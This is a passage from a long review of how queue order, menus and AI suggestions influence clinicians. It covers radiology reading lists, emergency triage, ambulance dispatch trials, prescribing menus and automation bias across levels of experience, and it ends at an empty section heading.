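Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million cases at a company that reads scans for hospitals remotely. Torres (2017), in *We are all terrible at managing our own time, scientists prove*, reports that the cases dated from 2005 to 2007. The company's system randomly assigned X-rays, CTs, MRIs and ultrasounds to radiologists, and the implicit policy was to read them in the order assigned.

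The radiologists described in Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage* departed from the order of their queue more than 42% of the time. They tended to read similar exams together, such as one chest X-ray after another, and to pick exams they expected to finish quickly. They skipped ahead more often when their queue was longer or contained a wider mix of exams.

Simply comparing cases read in and out of order could mislead, because radiologists might skip ahead more when they are tired or the cases are hard. Random assignment helped the researchers avoid this problem. It determined whether a radiologist's queue contained a quick exam or one similar to the last, which affects the temptation to skip ahead but shouldn't affect how long a given type of exam takes to read. Using this variation, the researchers found that reading out of order slowed radiologists down, by 13% per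 case according to Quartz.

The online appendix shows how the slowdown varied with the kind of departure from the queue order. The percentages below are calculated from the coefficients in one version of the model. They apply to a radiologist new to the company and are relative to an exam read in order that was neither similar to the previous one nor the quickest available.

| Exam read next | Change in reading time |
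|---|---|
| In order, similar to the last | 1% shorter |
| In order, quickest available | 2% longer |
| Out of order, neither similar nor quickest | 9% longer |
| Out of order, similar to the last | 6% longer |
| Out of order, quickest available | 15% longer |

The model adjusts for the type of exam and the number of images, so the radiologists weren't slower just because they had picked longer exams. Reading similar exams in a row helped slightly when they happened to come up together, but not when the radiologist had to look for them. Ibanez told Quartz that searching the queue and deciding what to read next takes longer than people realize. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the basic slowdown fell from about 9% to 5% when the researchers also adjusted for differences between hospitals.

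Torres reports that radiologists became 18.4% more likely to depart from the order with each year at the company. The slowdown from departing shrank by a little under one percentage point a year, so a radiologist would need almost ten years at the company before a basic departure took no extra time. Quartz reports that even the most experienced radiologists lost time. The researchers estimated that reading everything in order would have saved the company 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profit by 3%, according to Health Imaging.

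In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) reached the related conclusion that focusing on completing easy tasks hurts long-term performance.

These results measure speed, so they don't show whether skipping a scan harmed any patient. But a preference for quick exams is a particular problem for AI triage. At the Chicago hospital, chest CTs for suspected embolism took about 12 minutes to read, twice as long as the other exams on the same lists, so a radiologist who reads quick exams first will tend to put off the scans that an embolism tool checks. A flag may overcome this tendency. The two radiologists in Seoul read scans with bleeds much earlier once they had the AI scores, but that study looked only at the order of head CTs, so it can't show whether a flagged CT would be read before a quick X-ray.

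Pay can also influence the choice. In 2023, Bernardo Quiroga's team at West Virginia University published a study of more than 2.1 million exams from 62 hospitals, read by 115 off-site radiologists between 2014 and 2017. The radiologists picked exams from a shared pool, and the hospitals had labeled each exam "hyperacute", "stat", "expedited" or "routine", from most to least urgent. The radiologists appeared to favor better-paying exams over more urgent ones, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*. Quiroga blamed an intense focus on relative value units, the points that measure the work in an exam and often determine a radiologist's pay. An AI flag can change an exam's priority but not its points, so a hospital that pays per exam may need to change how it pays radiologists as well as the order of the queue.

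### How emergency departments choose the next patient

Emergency departments face a similar choice of which patient to see next each time a doctor becomes free. A triage nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency level, and most US hospitals use the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Patients at levels 1 and 2 see a doctor within minutes, while the choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends mainly on how many tests and treatments the nurse expects the patient to need (ACEP Now, 2023). Canada's scale also has five levels, but adds a target wait for each. Level 1 patients, who need resuscitation, should see a doctor immediately, level 2 patients within 15 minutes, level 3 within 30 minutes, level 4 within an hour and level 5 within two hours. A department should meet the target for 95% of its level 2 patients, for example, and 90% of its level 3 patients.

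The scale doesn't specify who should go first within a level, or whether a level 3 patient who has waited an hour should go before a level 2 patient who has just arrived. *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2019) examined how staff made these choices in more than 186,000 admissions at four Vancouver-area emergency departments between April 2013 and November 2014. The chief nurse or an administrator usually chose the next patient, occasionally with input from a doctor. They could see each patient's age, complaint, triage level and waiting time on a screen.

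Staff broke the order of arrival 39.7% of the time within level 2 and 52.8% of the time within level 3. When patients from both levels were waiting, staff chose a level 3 patient 57.1% of the time, but level 3 patients outnumbered level 2 patients by about three to one, so even a random choice would usually have favored level 3. At one hospital, if a patient from each level had just arrived, the odds of choosing the level 2 patient were about four and a half times those of choosing the level 3 patient.

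At another hospital, waiting time affected which patient went next much more at the start of a wait than later. Each minute multiplied a level 2 patient's odds of going next by 1.345, so ten minutes multiplied them by about 19. After 13.6 minutes, close to the 15-minute target, an extra hour raised the odds by only about 6%. For level 3 patients, the effect weakened after about 19 minutes, though an extra hour still raised their odds by roughly 35% to 70%.

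Most patients had already waited beyond these points. Depending on the hospital, only 23% to 43% of level 2 patients met the 15-minute target. Eric Park, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that doctors might unconsciously favor patients who are still within the target, because those patients still count as a success. The hospitals faced no financial penalty for missing the targets, but the public could look up their performance.

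A hospital that adds a maximum wait to an AI-sorted reading list could run into the same problem. In the Hamburg simulation, an X-ray that passed the limit went straight to the top of the list, which works if radiologists read from the top. If they choose which exams to read, and managers judge them by the share they read within the limit, they have little reason to pick one that is already late. Reporting the longest waits as well would give them a reason to read late exams.

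Ding and colleagues found no strong evidence that the Vancouver staff, unlike the radiologists, chose patients by how long treatment would take. The staff usually weren't choosing patients they would treat themselves, and everyone received a fixed salary for the shift, so they had less to gain from picking easy cases. At the end of a doctor's shift, however, staff were more likely to choose a less urgent patient. The researchers left these last choices, about 8% of the data, out of their main analysis.

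Some departures from the queue order were probably good clinical decisions. Two patients at the same triage level can have quite different conditions, and a nurse may notice that one is getting worse. The records include the complaint but not everything the nurse saw, so the percentages count justified departures along with mistakes.

### AI suggestions for triage nurses

AI can influence an emergency queue by suggesting a triage level before the nurse assigns one. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. It uses the patient's age, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees a suggested level with a short explanation,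 and can accept that level or choose another.

The researchers compared 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and after the change at each site. The share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Many of the patients at the lowest levels could then go to a fast-track area. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

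The large change in the levels nurses assigned suggests that they often took the advice. But the paper doesn't report how often they chose a different level, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in how the departments worked caused the difference. Some of the authors work for companies in the group that sells the tool.

Other work on triage nurses also lacks override rates. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments between June and August 2025, after they had used an AI triage system for at least three months. It measured their intention to use the system, which may differ from how often they follow it when they disagree with it.

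Overriding a suggestion is more likely to help if nurses know things that the software doesn't. In a study that Mount Sinai announced in August 2025, more than 500 nurses in seven New York hospitals predicted which patients would need admission, as did a machine learning model. Across nearly 50,000 visits, adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't significantly improve accuracy, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. But predicting admission isn't the same as judging urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

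### A randomized trial in ambulance dispatch

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often staff override a suggested priority. It reports a randomized trial, run at two Swedish dispatch centers from February 2021 to December 2024, of situations in which two or more low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. Such trials are rare. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026), found five studies of AI for dispatch decisions, and only one was a randomized trial.

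In half of the situations, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient whom the software rated as highest risk. In the rest, the software calculated risk scores but didn't show them. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance. The researchers judged each choice by the patients' National Early Warning Scores, which combine vital signs such as pulse and temperature, using the ambulance crews' first measurements. A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest early warning score, or if the patients' early warning scores were tied.

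| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Chose the patient the software rated highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct choices | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from starting the comparison to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Dispatchers therefore overrode the suggestion 19.1% of the time. But the 80.9% agreement overstates the software's influence, because dispatchers who couldn't see the suggestion still picked the same patient 54.0% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, the suggestion seems to have changed dispatchers' minds a little under 60% of the time. A hospital that reports only its override rate could also overstate a tool's influence, because staff would never override a tool that always matched the choice they would have made without it.

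The improvement in correct choices was modest and barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The trial ended before reaching its planned 1,500 situations. The researchers say that even changing the random numbers they used to fill in missing data could make the result nonsignificant. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so neither group did very well.

Spangler and colleagues estimated that dispatchers would have been correct 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the software's suggestion. They were actually correct 68.3% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the 19.1% of situations in which they overrode the software, where their choices were correct about 20 percentage points less often than its suggestions would have been. The researchers added this analysis after the trial and judged the choices by vital signs alone. A dispatcher who put a patient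 in severe pain ahead of one with a slight fever could have had a good reason and still been counted as wrong.

Dispatchers also followed the software's suggestions almost equally often whether the screen showed high or low confidence (81.7% and 80.3%), even though the suggestions were correct 78.5% of the time at high confidence and 67.4% at low confidence. Relying on the software at high confidence and on the dispatchers at low confidence would have been correct 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as always following the software.

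The trial excluded many situations in which an override would have been useful. The researchers told dispatchers to leave out cases where something other than medical risk should determine priority, such as the distance to each patient, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or health workers already at the scene. The software had no good way to account for these factors. The remaining overrides were mostly disagreements about medical risk, where the software was more likely to be right.

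Staff may also ignore AI advice so often that it has no effect. Spangler and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Blomberg and colleagues (2021) in which software alerted emergency call-takers to possible cardiac arrests. The alerts made no measurable difference, which the researchers attributed to staff not acting on them. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, when the computer assigned a comparison to the group without suggestions, some dispatchers may have repeated it to get the advice.

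### Patient inboxes and other slow queues

Doctors' message inboxes are another queue that AI could sort. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) presents a test for software that compares two patient messages at a time, along with data from the patients' records, and decides which is more urgent. Many such comparisons can put a whole inbox in order. The paper's two models ranked messages better on average than the other methods it tested.

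The test doesn't measure whether doctors would follow the new order, so it gives no override rate. It probably also makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the clinicians' responses made clear which patient was more urgent. A real inbox would contain many close calls, which would give doctors more reason to disagree with the ranking.

The researchers warn that a low-urgency message could stay at the bottom of the inbox as more urgent ones keep arriving. They suggest including waiting time in the ranking, partly because some health systems require a reply within 72 hours however minor the question. The Vancouver results suggest that a message's priority should keep rising after the deadline passes. The same applies to specialist referrals and to teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess photographs of patients' skin. Cases can wait in these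 queues for days or weeks, which gives others plenty of time to overtake a low-ranked one.

### Which departures to keep

Departing from the list can help when the clinician knows something the list doesn't show. An emergency doctor may phone to say that a patient is getting worse, or a radiologist may know that a flagged bleed is an old one that the patient's doctors are already treating. The hospitals in Quiroga's study also labeled some exams "expedited". These have little medical urgency, but the patient may be waiting for the result to go home, and reading the exam sooner can free a bed (Medical Xpress, 2023). An AI tool that uses only the images doesn't have this kind of information, so a hospital that forced radiologists to follow the tool's order would prevent them from acting on what they know.

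Picking an exam because it is quick or well paid has nothing to do with the patient's need. Software can make this harder by opening the next exam automatically instead of showing the whole list, which should also save radiologists time searching. In a Swedish study, dispatchers took less than half as long to send the ambulance when the screen suggested one patient, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

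The two kinds of departure look the same in a log of which exams radiologists opened and when. In *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*, Zipkin reports that Ibanez and colleagues recommend that workers say when they depart from the assigned order and why they think it helps, so that the organization can test the idea. A radiology department could do this by asking for a one-click reason whenever someone skips a flagged exam. If most of the skipped exams were follow-up scans of known bleeds, the department could stop the tool from moving those scans up. If most were long CTs passed over for quick X-rays, the department would have good grounds for opening flagged exams automatically.

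## How the order of a list sways clinical choices

The order of a list can influence clinicians even when they are free to ignore it. Most research on this covers menus, such as the list of drugs on a prescribing screen, where a clinician picks one item and an item's position can determine whether anyone chooses it at all. A radiologist's reading list is instead a queue, in which someone eventually handles every case, so position affects only when they handle it and perhaps how carefully.

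Results from menus apply only partly to AI triage. A doctor who takes the first drug on a menu too readily may give the patient the wrong treatment, whereas a radiologist who always opens the top exam makes other patients wait. The two situations are more alike when radiologists choose their own next exam, because they are then picking from a menu, though the exams they skip stay on the list.

### Position bias, primacy and recency

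Position bias is the tendency to choose items near the top of a list more often than lower ones, regardless of how good they are. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, measured it in software that had made ten million recommendations of related articles. The software shuffled some of the lists at random, so their top items were no more relevant on average than the rest, but users still clicked on them more often. In clinical work, a doctor with this bias might search for a drug and choose the first version listed, even though one further down would be safer.

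*Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025) defines a primacy effect as information received early influencing the final judgment more than information received later, and a recency effect as the reverse.

Curley, Young and colleagues (1988), in *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, had medical students go through a series of cases and judge how strongly two things were related, as a symptom and a disease might be. The early cases influenced the students too much. This primacy effect shrank when the researchers warned students that they would have to recall how often each kind of case had occurred, which suggests that students who weren't warned had paid less attention as the series went on.

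Doctors can give more weight to the information they read last when judging a single patient. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent 400 family physicians a short description of a young woman with painful urination, and 315 returned usable answers. The history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, but the laboratory results did not. Two groups read the same information, one with the laboratory results last and the other with the history and examination last. Both put the chance of infection at about 67% after reading the main complaint. Physicians who read the laboratory results last ended at 50.9%, while those who read the history and examination last ended at 59.1% (p = 0.03).

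*Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996) reported a similar result in an earlier experiment. Family physicians read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance, a normal head CT and a history of lung cancer. They estimated the chances of a brain tumor and of a transient ischemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain. They judged an attack less likely when they read about the lung cancer last, whether they gave one estimate at the end or revised it after every fact. A well-known model by Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted that earlier facts would have more influence on the single estimate, so the direction of an order effect is hard to predict even in simple experiments.

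Patients can be sensitive to order too. In *Presenting risks and benefits to patients* (2002), by Bergus, Levin and Elstein, people viewed low-risk treatments less favorably when they learned about the risks after the benefits. Order made no difference for high-risk treatments.

Radiologists usually see an AI flag before they see the images. A primacy effect would give the flag too much weight, and a recency effect would favor the images. The experiments with doctors found a recency effect, which is mildly reassuring. But those doctors were weighing a few written facts, while a radiologist first has to find a bleed, and the flag may affect how hard they look.

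The order of cases could also matter, for example if a run of correct suggestions made people accept the next one without checking it. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012) tested this with eight cases. Some participants saw four correct suggestions and then four incorrect ones, and others saw the reverse. The researchers found no sign that earlier suggestions changed how readily people accepted later ones, though four cases is a very short run compared with months of using the same software.

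### Drug menus in electronic records

The largest study of clinical menus comes from English general practice. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing* (MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) examined almost 2.6 million prescriptions from 2018 for ciclosporin and tacrolimus, which help prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, and diltiazem, which treats angina and high blood pressure. Under national guidance, doctors should prescribe these drugs by brand name (for diltiazem, only at higher doses), because different versions may not have the same effect. Doctors used the generic name in 12.3% of the prescriptions.

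How often they did so depended heavily on their software. In practices using the EMIS system, an average of 22.7% of diltiazem prescriptions broke the guidance, compared with 7.0% in practices using its main competitor, SystmOne. After adjustment for region, patients' ages, deprivation and other factors, the odds of a breach were about four times as high with EMIS. The figures for ciclosporin and tacrolimus were similar.

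A senior pharmacist then tried both systems on a test patient. When the pharmacist searched EMIS for a brand name, the generic version came first. SystmOne returned no results for generic names unless the user ticked a box to include "non-prescribable" items. The fourfold difference therefore reflects more than order, because EMIS put the unsafe choice first and SystmOne hid it by default. EMIS also showed the advice to use a brand name alongside other alerts, while SystmOne showed it alone.

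The practices were not randomly assigned their software, but it is hard to think of another difference between them that would produce such a large gap for these particular drugs. EMIS changed its system after MacKenna's team released a preprint, and the team planned to measure the effect 12 months later, which would be a better test than comparing practices.

Adding a warning may do less than fixing the menu. MacKenna and colleagues cite a small study of EMIS in which 117 alerts led doctors to check a prescription on three occasions and never to change one. Similarly, in radiology, notifications that left the list order unchanged usually saved less time than reordering the list.

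Some menu errors are slips. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* (2010) describes doctors who mistakenly ordered the drug next to the one they wanted on the menu. One ordered methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic. Pharmacy staff thought this mistake very unlikely in a handwritten prescription because the drugs are so different. Moving the right drug to the top of the menu wouldn't necessarily prevent these slips, since the drug listed next to it could be just as dangerous.

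Menus can also make records less accurate. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (2023), a systematic review, covers software in which doctors record why they are prescribing a drug. In one study, the recorded reasons became less accurate with each option added to the menu. In another, the odds of an accurate reason were a quarter as high when doctors picked it from a list as when they typed it. The researchers in the first study thought that some doctors had picked a wrong reason and others had typed nonsense, which prescribers described as a way around an approval system. Changing the order of the menu would do little to prevent such entries.

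A better layout can still save time. In *Comparison of alphabetical versus categorical display format for medication order entry* (2012), a simulation of an anesthesia record, users entered drugs faster from a list grouped by category than from an alphabetical one. The result doesn't show that grouping changed which drugs they chose.

### When the number of options changes the choice

Adding an option to a list can change what doctors choose, even if the order of the list has no effect. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, asked family physicians about a patient with osteoarthritis. When one drug was available, 72% would prescribe it. When two were available, only 53% would prescribe either (p < 0.005). The researchers concluded that some physicians prescribed neither drug because they found it hard to choose between them.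 The study varied which options were available, not their order, although it is often cited alongside research on order effects.

The finding has not held up well. In the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and found no difference. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomized trial of 402 US physicians, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. Each physician considered two patients, one with hip pain who was due to be referred to a surgeon and one with back pain who had asked for more opioids. The alternatives were similar anti-inflammatory drugs. Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when the list offered one and in 62.1% when it offered two or more.

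Random clicking would also raise the share choosing an alternative as the list grew, to 67% with two alternatives, 75% with three and 80% with four. In the back pain case, the only one with longer lists, the actual shares were 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have mentally grouped the drugs and taken the group's size as a hint about what to do.

Altinger's team also cites a 2015 experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues on order sets, which are menus of treatments for a condition. When the menu grouped the aggressive treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line, physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive one. This effect comes from grouping, so a hospital could influence prescribing without reordering the treatments.

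### Early lists of possible diagnoses

Software can also give doctors a list of diagnoses to consider. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested such lists with 297 family doctors (GPs) in England, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list right after reading the patient's background and reason for the visit, a second saw one only after giving a first diagnosis, and a third worked without one.

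The GPs who received a list of diagnoses early were right 69% of the time, compared with 63% for those without a list (p = 0.027). Those who received the list late were right 65% of the time, which was not a significant improvement over having no list. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one, so software that sometimes leaves it out would probably help less.

The researchers put the diagnoses in a different random order for each GP because they worried that doctors might ignore those low on the list. The six-point gain therefore came from the content and timing of the list rather than a useful ranking.

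*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) tested a partly ranked list. It put common diseases first, then uncommon and rare ones, with a random order inside each group. The order changed as the GPs entered symptoms. The 34 GPs, who saw actors playing patients, made the right diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58.3% with it (p = 0.003). The gain was slightly larger than in the 2014 trial, but the cases and methods differed too much to attribute the difference to the ranking.

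It is not clear why early lists of suggested diagnoses help. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues expected the lists to make doctors less certain of their initial diagnosis. In the first experiment, they told 194 family physicians that the list was in alphabetical order. The physicians changed their initial diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

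In the second experiment, which used a shorter list, the 248 physicians changed their first diagnosis slightly less often with the list than without it (15% compared with 19%, again not significant). With the list, they also rated neutral information as more supportive of their first diagnosis (5.82 out of 10, compared with 5.46). Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors who see their own diagnosis on a list may take this as confirmation. If so, a list can reinforce a mistaken diagnosis wherever that diagnosis appears on it.

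Position seemed to matter in a study of older diagnostic software. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) gave 70 residents difficult written cases and a program called Quick Medical Reference in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed*. Whether residents changed their diagnoses after using the program was related to whether the correct diagnosis was among its top ten. But the residents decided how to use the program, and those already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get it near the top. A resident's skill could therefore affect both the ranking and the final answer.

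### When the AI's first suggestion is wrong

AI-generated lists can pull doctors toward wrong diagnoses. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), Harada, Katsukura and colleagues gave 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases, and half of the doctors also saw a list of ten diagnoses suggested by AI for each case. Each doctor could name up to three diagnoses per case. Of the diagnoses named by doctors who saw the list, 70.2% were on it, compared with 55.1% for doctors who did not see it. In the eight cases where the list omitted the correct diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses named by doctors who saw it were still on it, about 15 percentage points more than for doctors who did not.

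The main results of *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021) show how gains and losses can cancel out. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, doctors who saw it were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for doctors who did not. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, they were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 38.6%. Neither difference was significant in such a small trial, and overall accuracy was nearly equal (57.4% with the list and 56.3% without it).

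The best recent evidence on how a wrong top item affects clinicians' choices comes from radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two images. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model: a single diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

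| Advice | Cases where the first or only diagnosis was wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 of 20 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30.4% |

The results depended on whether the AI's explanation was correct. In the seven cases where the ranked list put a wrong diagnosis first, radiologists usually gave that diagnosis, even though the correct one was further down the list in three of them. Overall, radiologists who saw the ranked list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, not a significant difference. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

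This doesn't prove that the top position misled them. The single suggestion was correct in at least two of the seven cases, so the groups did not see the same errors. Some of the wrong diagnoses may also be ones that many radiologists would give without help. The ranked list also differed from the single suggestion in length and number of options. Spitzer and colleagues think that five named diagnoses may look like a complete set, which would discourage doctors from thinking of others. That would explain why they stayed within the list, but not why they preferred its first item.

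Newer models would probably put the correct diagnosis first more often, but doctors would then have more reason to trust the ranking and might check it less.

*DiagLink* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that gives each suggested diagnosis a likelihood score and shows the evidence for it. Physicians rated their trust in 36 suggestions from 12 cases, averaging 81 for correct diagnoses and 30 for incorrect ones. The researchers concluded that the system did not noticeably anchor physicians to its suggestions. However, rating each diagnosis separately encourages physicians to consider every one, which a busy doctor choosing from a list may not do.

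More of this support is moving into live consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomized simulation, tested a voice-based tool that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. It found a sign that physicians relied too much on the AI.

### Trust in the ranking or the pull of the top

Choosing the top item is often sensible. *Accuracy and Effects of Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2020) checked a diagnostic program against 27,250 hospital records. The program's first suggestion was correct in 75.5% of them, its second in another 8.5% and its third in another 3.6%. A doctor who knew nothing else about the patient would be right most often by always choosing the first suggestion. Position bias means favoring the top item more than the accuracy of the ranking justifies.

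Shuffling the list removes the link between rank and accuracy, but people may still choose the first item because they assume the software put the best one there. This could explain some of the clicks in the digital library. People may also notice that the order makes no sense. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), about a website where customers look for professionals, warns that people who see a random list may stop trusting the ranking. The experiment would then measure a different bias from the one in normal use.

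A better experiment would give two groups of doctors the same shuffled lists of diagnoses, telling one group that the software had ranked them and the other that the order was random. Any preference for the top diagnoses in the second group would show the effect of position alone, and any additional preference in the first group would show the effect of trust in the ranking.

None of these studies of diagnosis lists both shuffled the order and reported which position doctors chose from. Kostopoulou's team shuffled its lists in 2014 but reported accuracy only for each list as a whole. Kourtidis and colleagues told doctors the order was alphabetical, which removed the reason to trust it, but measured only how certain doctors were and whether they changed their diagnosis. Spitzer's lists were always ranked.

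O'Neill's hemorrhage study came closer to isolating the effect of position, using a reading list. Only reordering the list shortened the wait, even though a marker had already given radiologists the AI's opinion. Position therefore had an effect that the opinion alone did not, although the radiologists may simply have been reading from the top as usual.

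## Whether expertise protects clinicians from order and machine flags

Many participants in the experiments on lists and menus were students, residents or family doctors. A radiologist who has read thousands of head CTs may be harder to sway, because experienced readers get more information from the images. If they can see a bleed, a missing flag or a low place on the list should not change their diagnosis.

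But expertise also brings habits that could have the opposite effect. Experienced radiologists work quickly and recognize many findings by their pattern, so they may spend little time on an unflagged scan that looks normal at first glance. They may also have seen the tool be right hundreds of times, which makes trusting it reasonable but makes its occasional mistakes harder to catch. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

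If worklist order and machine flags sway experts less than novices, this may hold only for easy cases, and experts may not notice when they are swayed.

### Wrong suggestions at different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers varied. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice.

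| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the wrong ones, so there is little sign that they could tell the two apart. Very experienced readers rejected slightly fewer of the right suggestions and corrected almost half of the wrong ones.

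Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how accurate the readers would have been without one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes by commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had wrongly marked at least one finding as an aneurysm.

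The software wrongly marked some spots as aneurysms. Without it, the three inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at these spots. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software, but the study had too few readers to rule out a moderate effect on experts. The software also raised the share of aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%.

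The most recent experiment found an even sharper contrast among trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and varied whether the estimate was right. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

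Fourth-year residents resisted errors that misled radiologists with 15 years of experience in Dratsch's study, probably because the residents read written descriptions instead of images. If a report describes a suspicious mass and the AI gives a low risk of cancer, a trained reader can see the contradiction at once. On a real mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide whether the mass looks suspicious, and the AI's suggestion can influence that judgment.

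### Advice from a machine or a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow bad advice because it comes from a machine. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 internal medicine and emergency physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI model and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

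The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, so the danger seems to come from seeing an answer before making a diagnosis, whoever provides it. Among the radiologists, 27.5% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and 28.3% rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times, and 17.3% rejected the advice both times.

Gaube's team calls the first group "susceptible" and the second "critical", but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. Judging by the percentages, radiologists went wrong in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each radiologist had an even chance of error in each case, 25% would have failed both and 25% would have passed both, which is close to what happened. The other physicians went wrong in about 62% of these cases, so radiologists did somewhat better. Radiologists and other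 physicians probably both did worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the participant proposed instead.

### Why experience may not predict who gains

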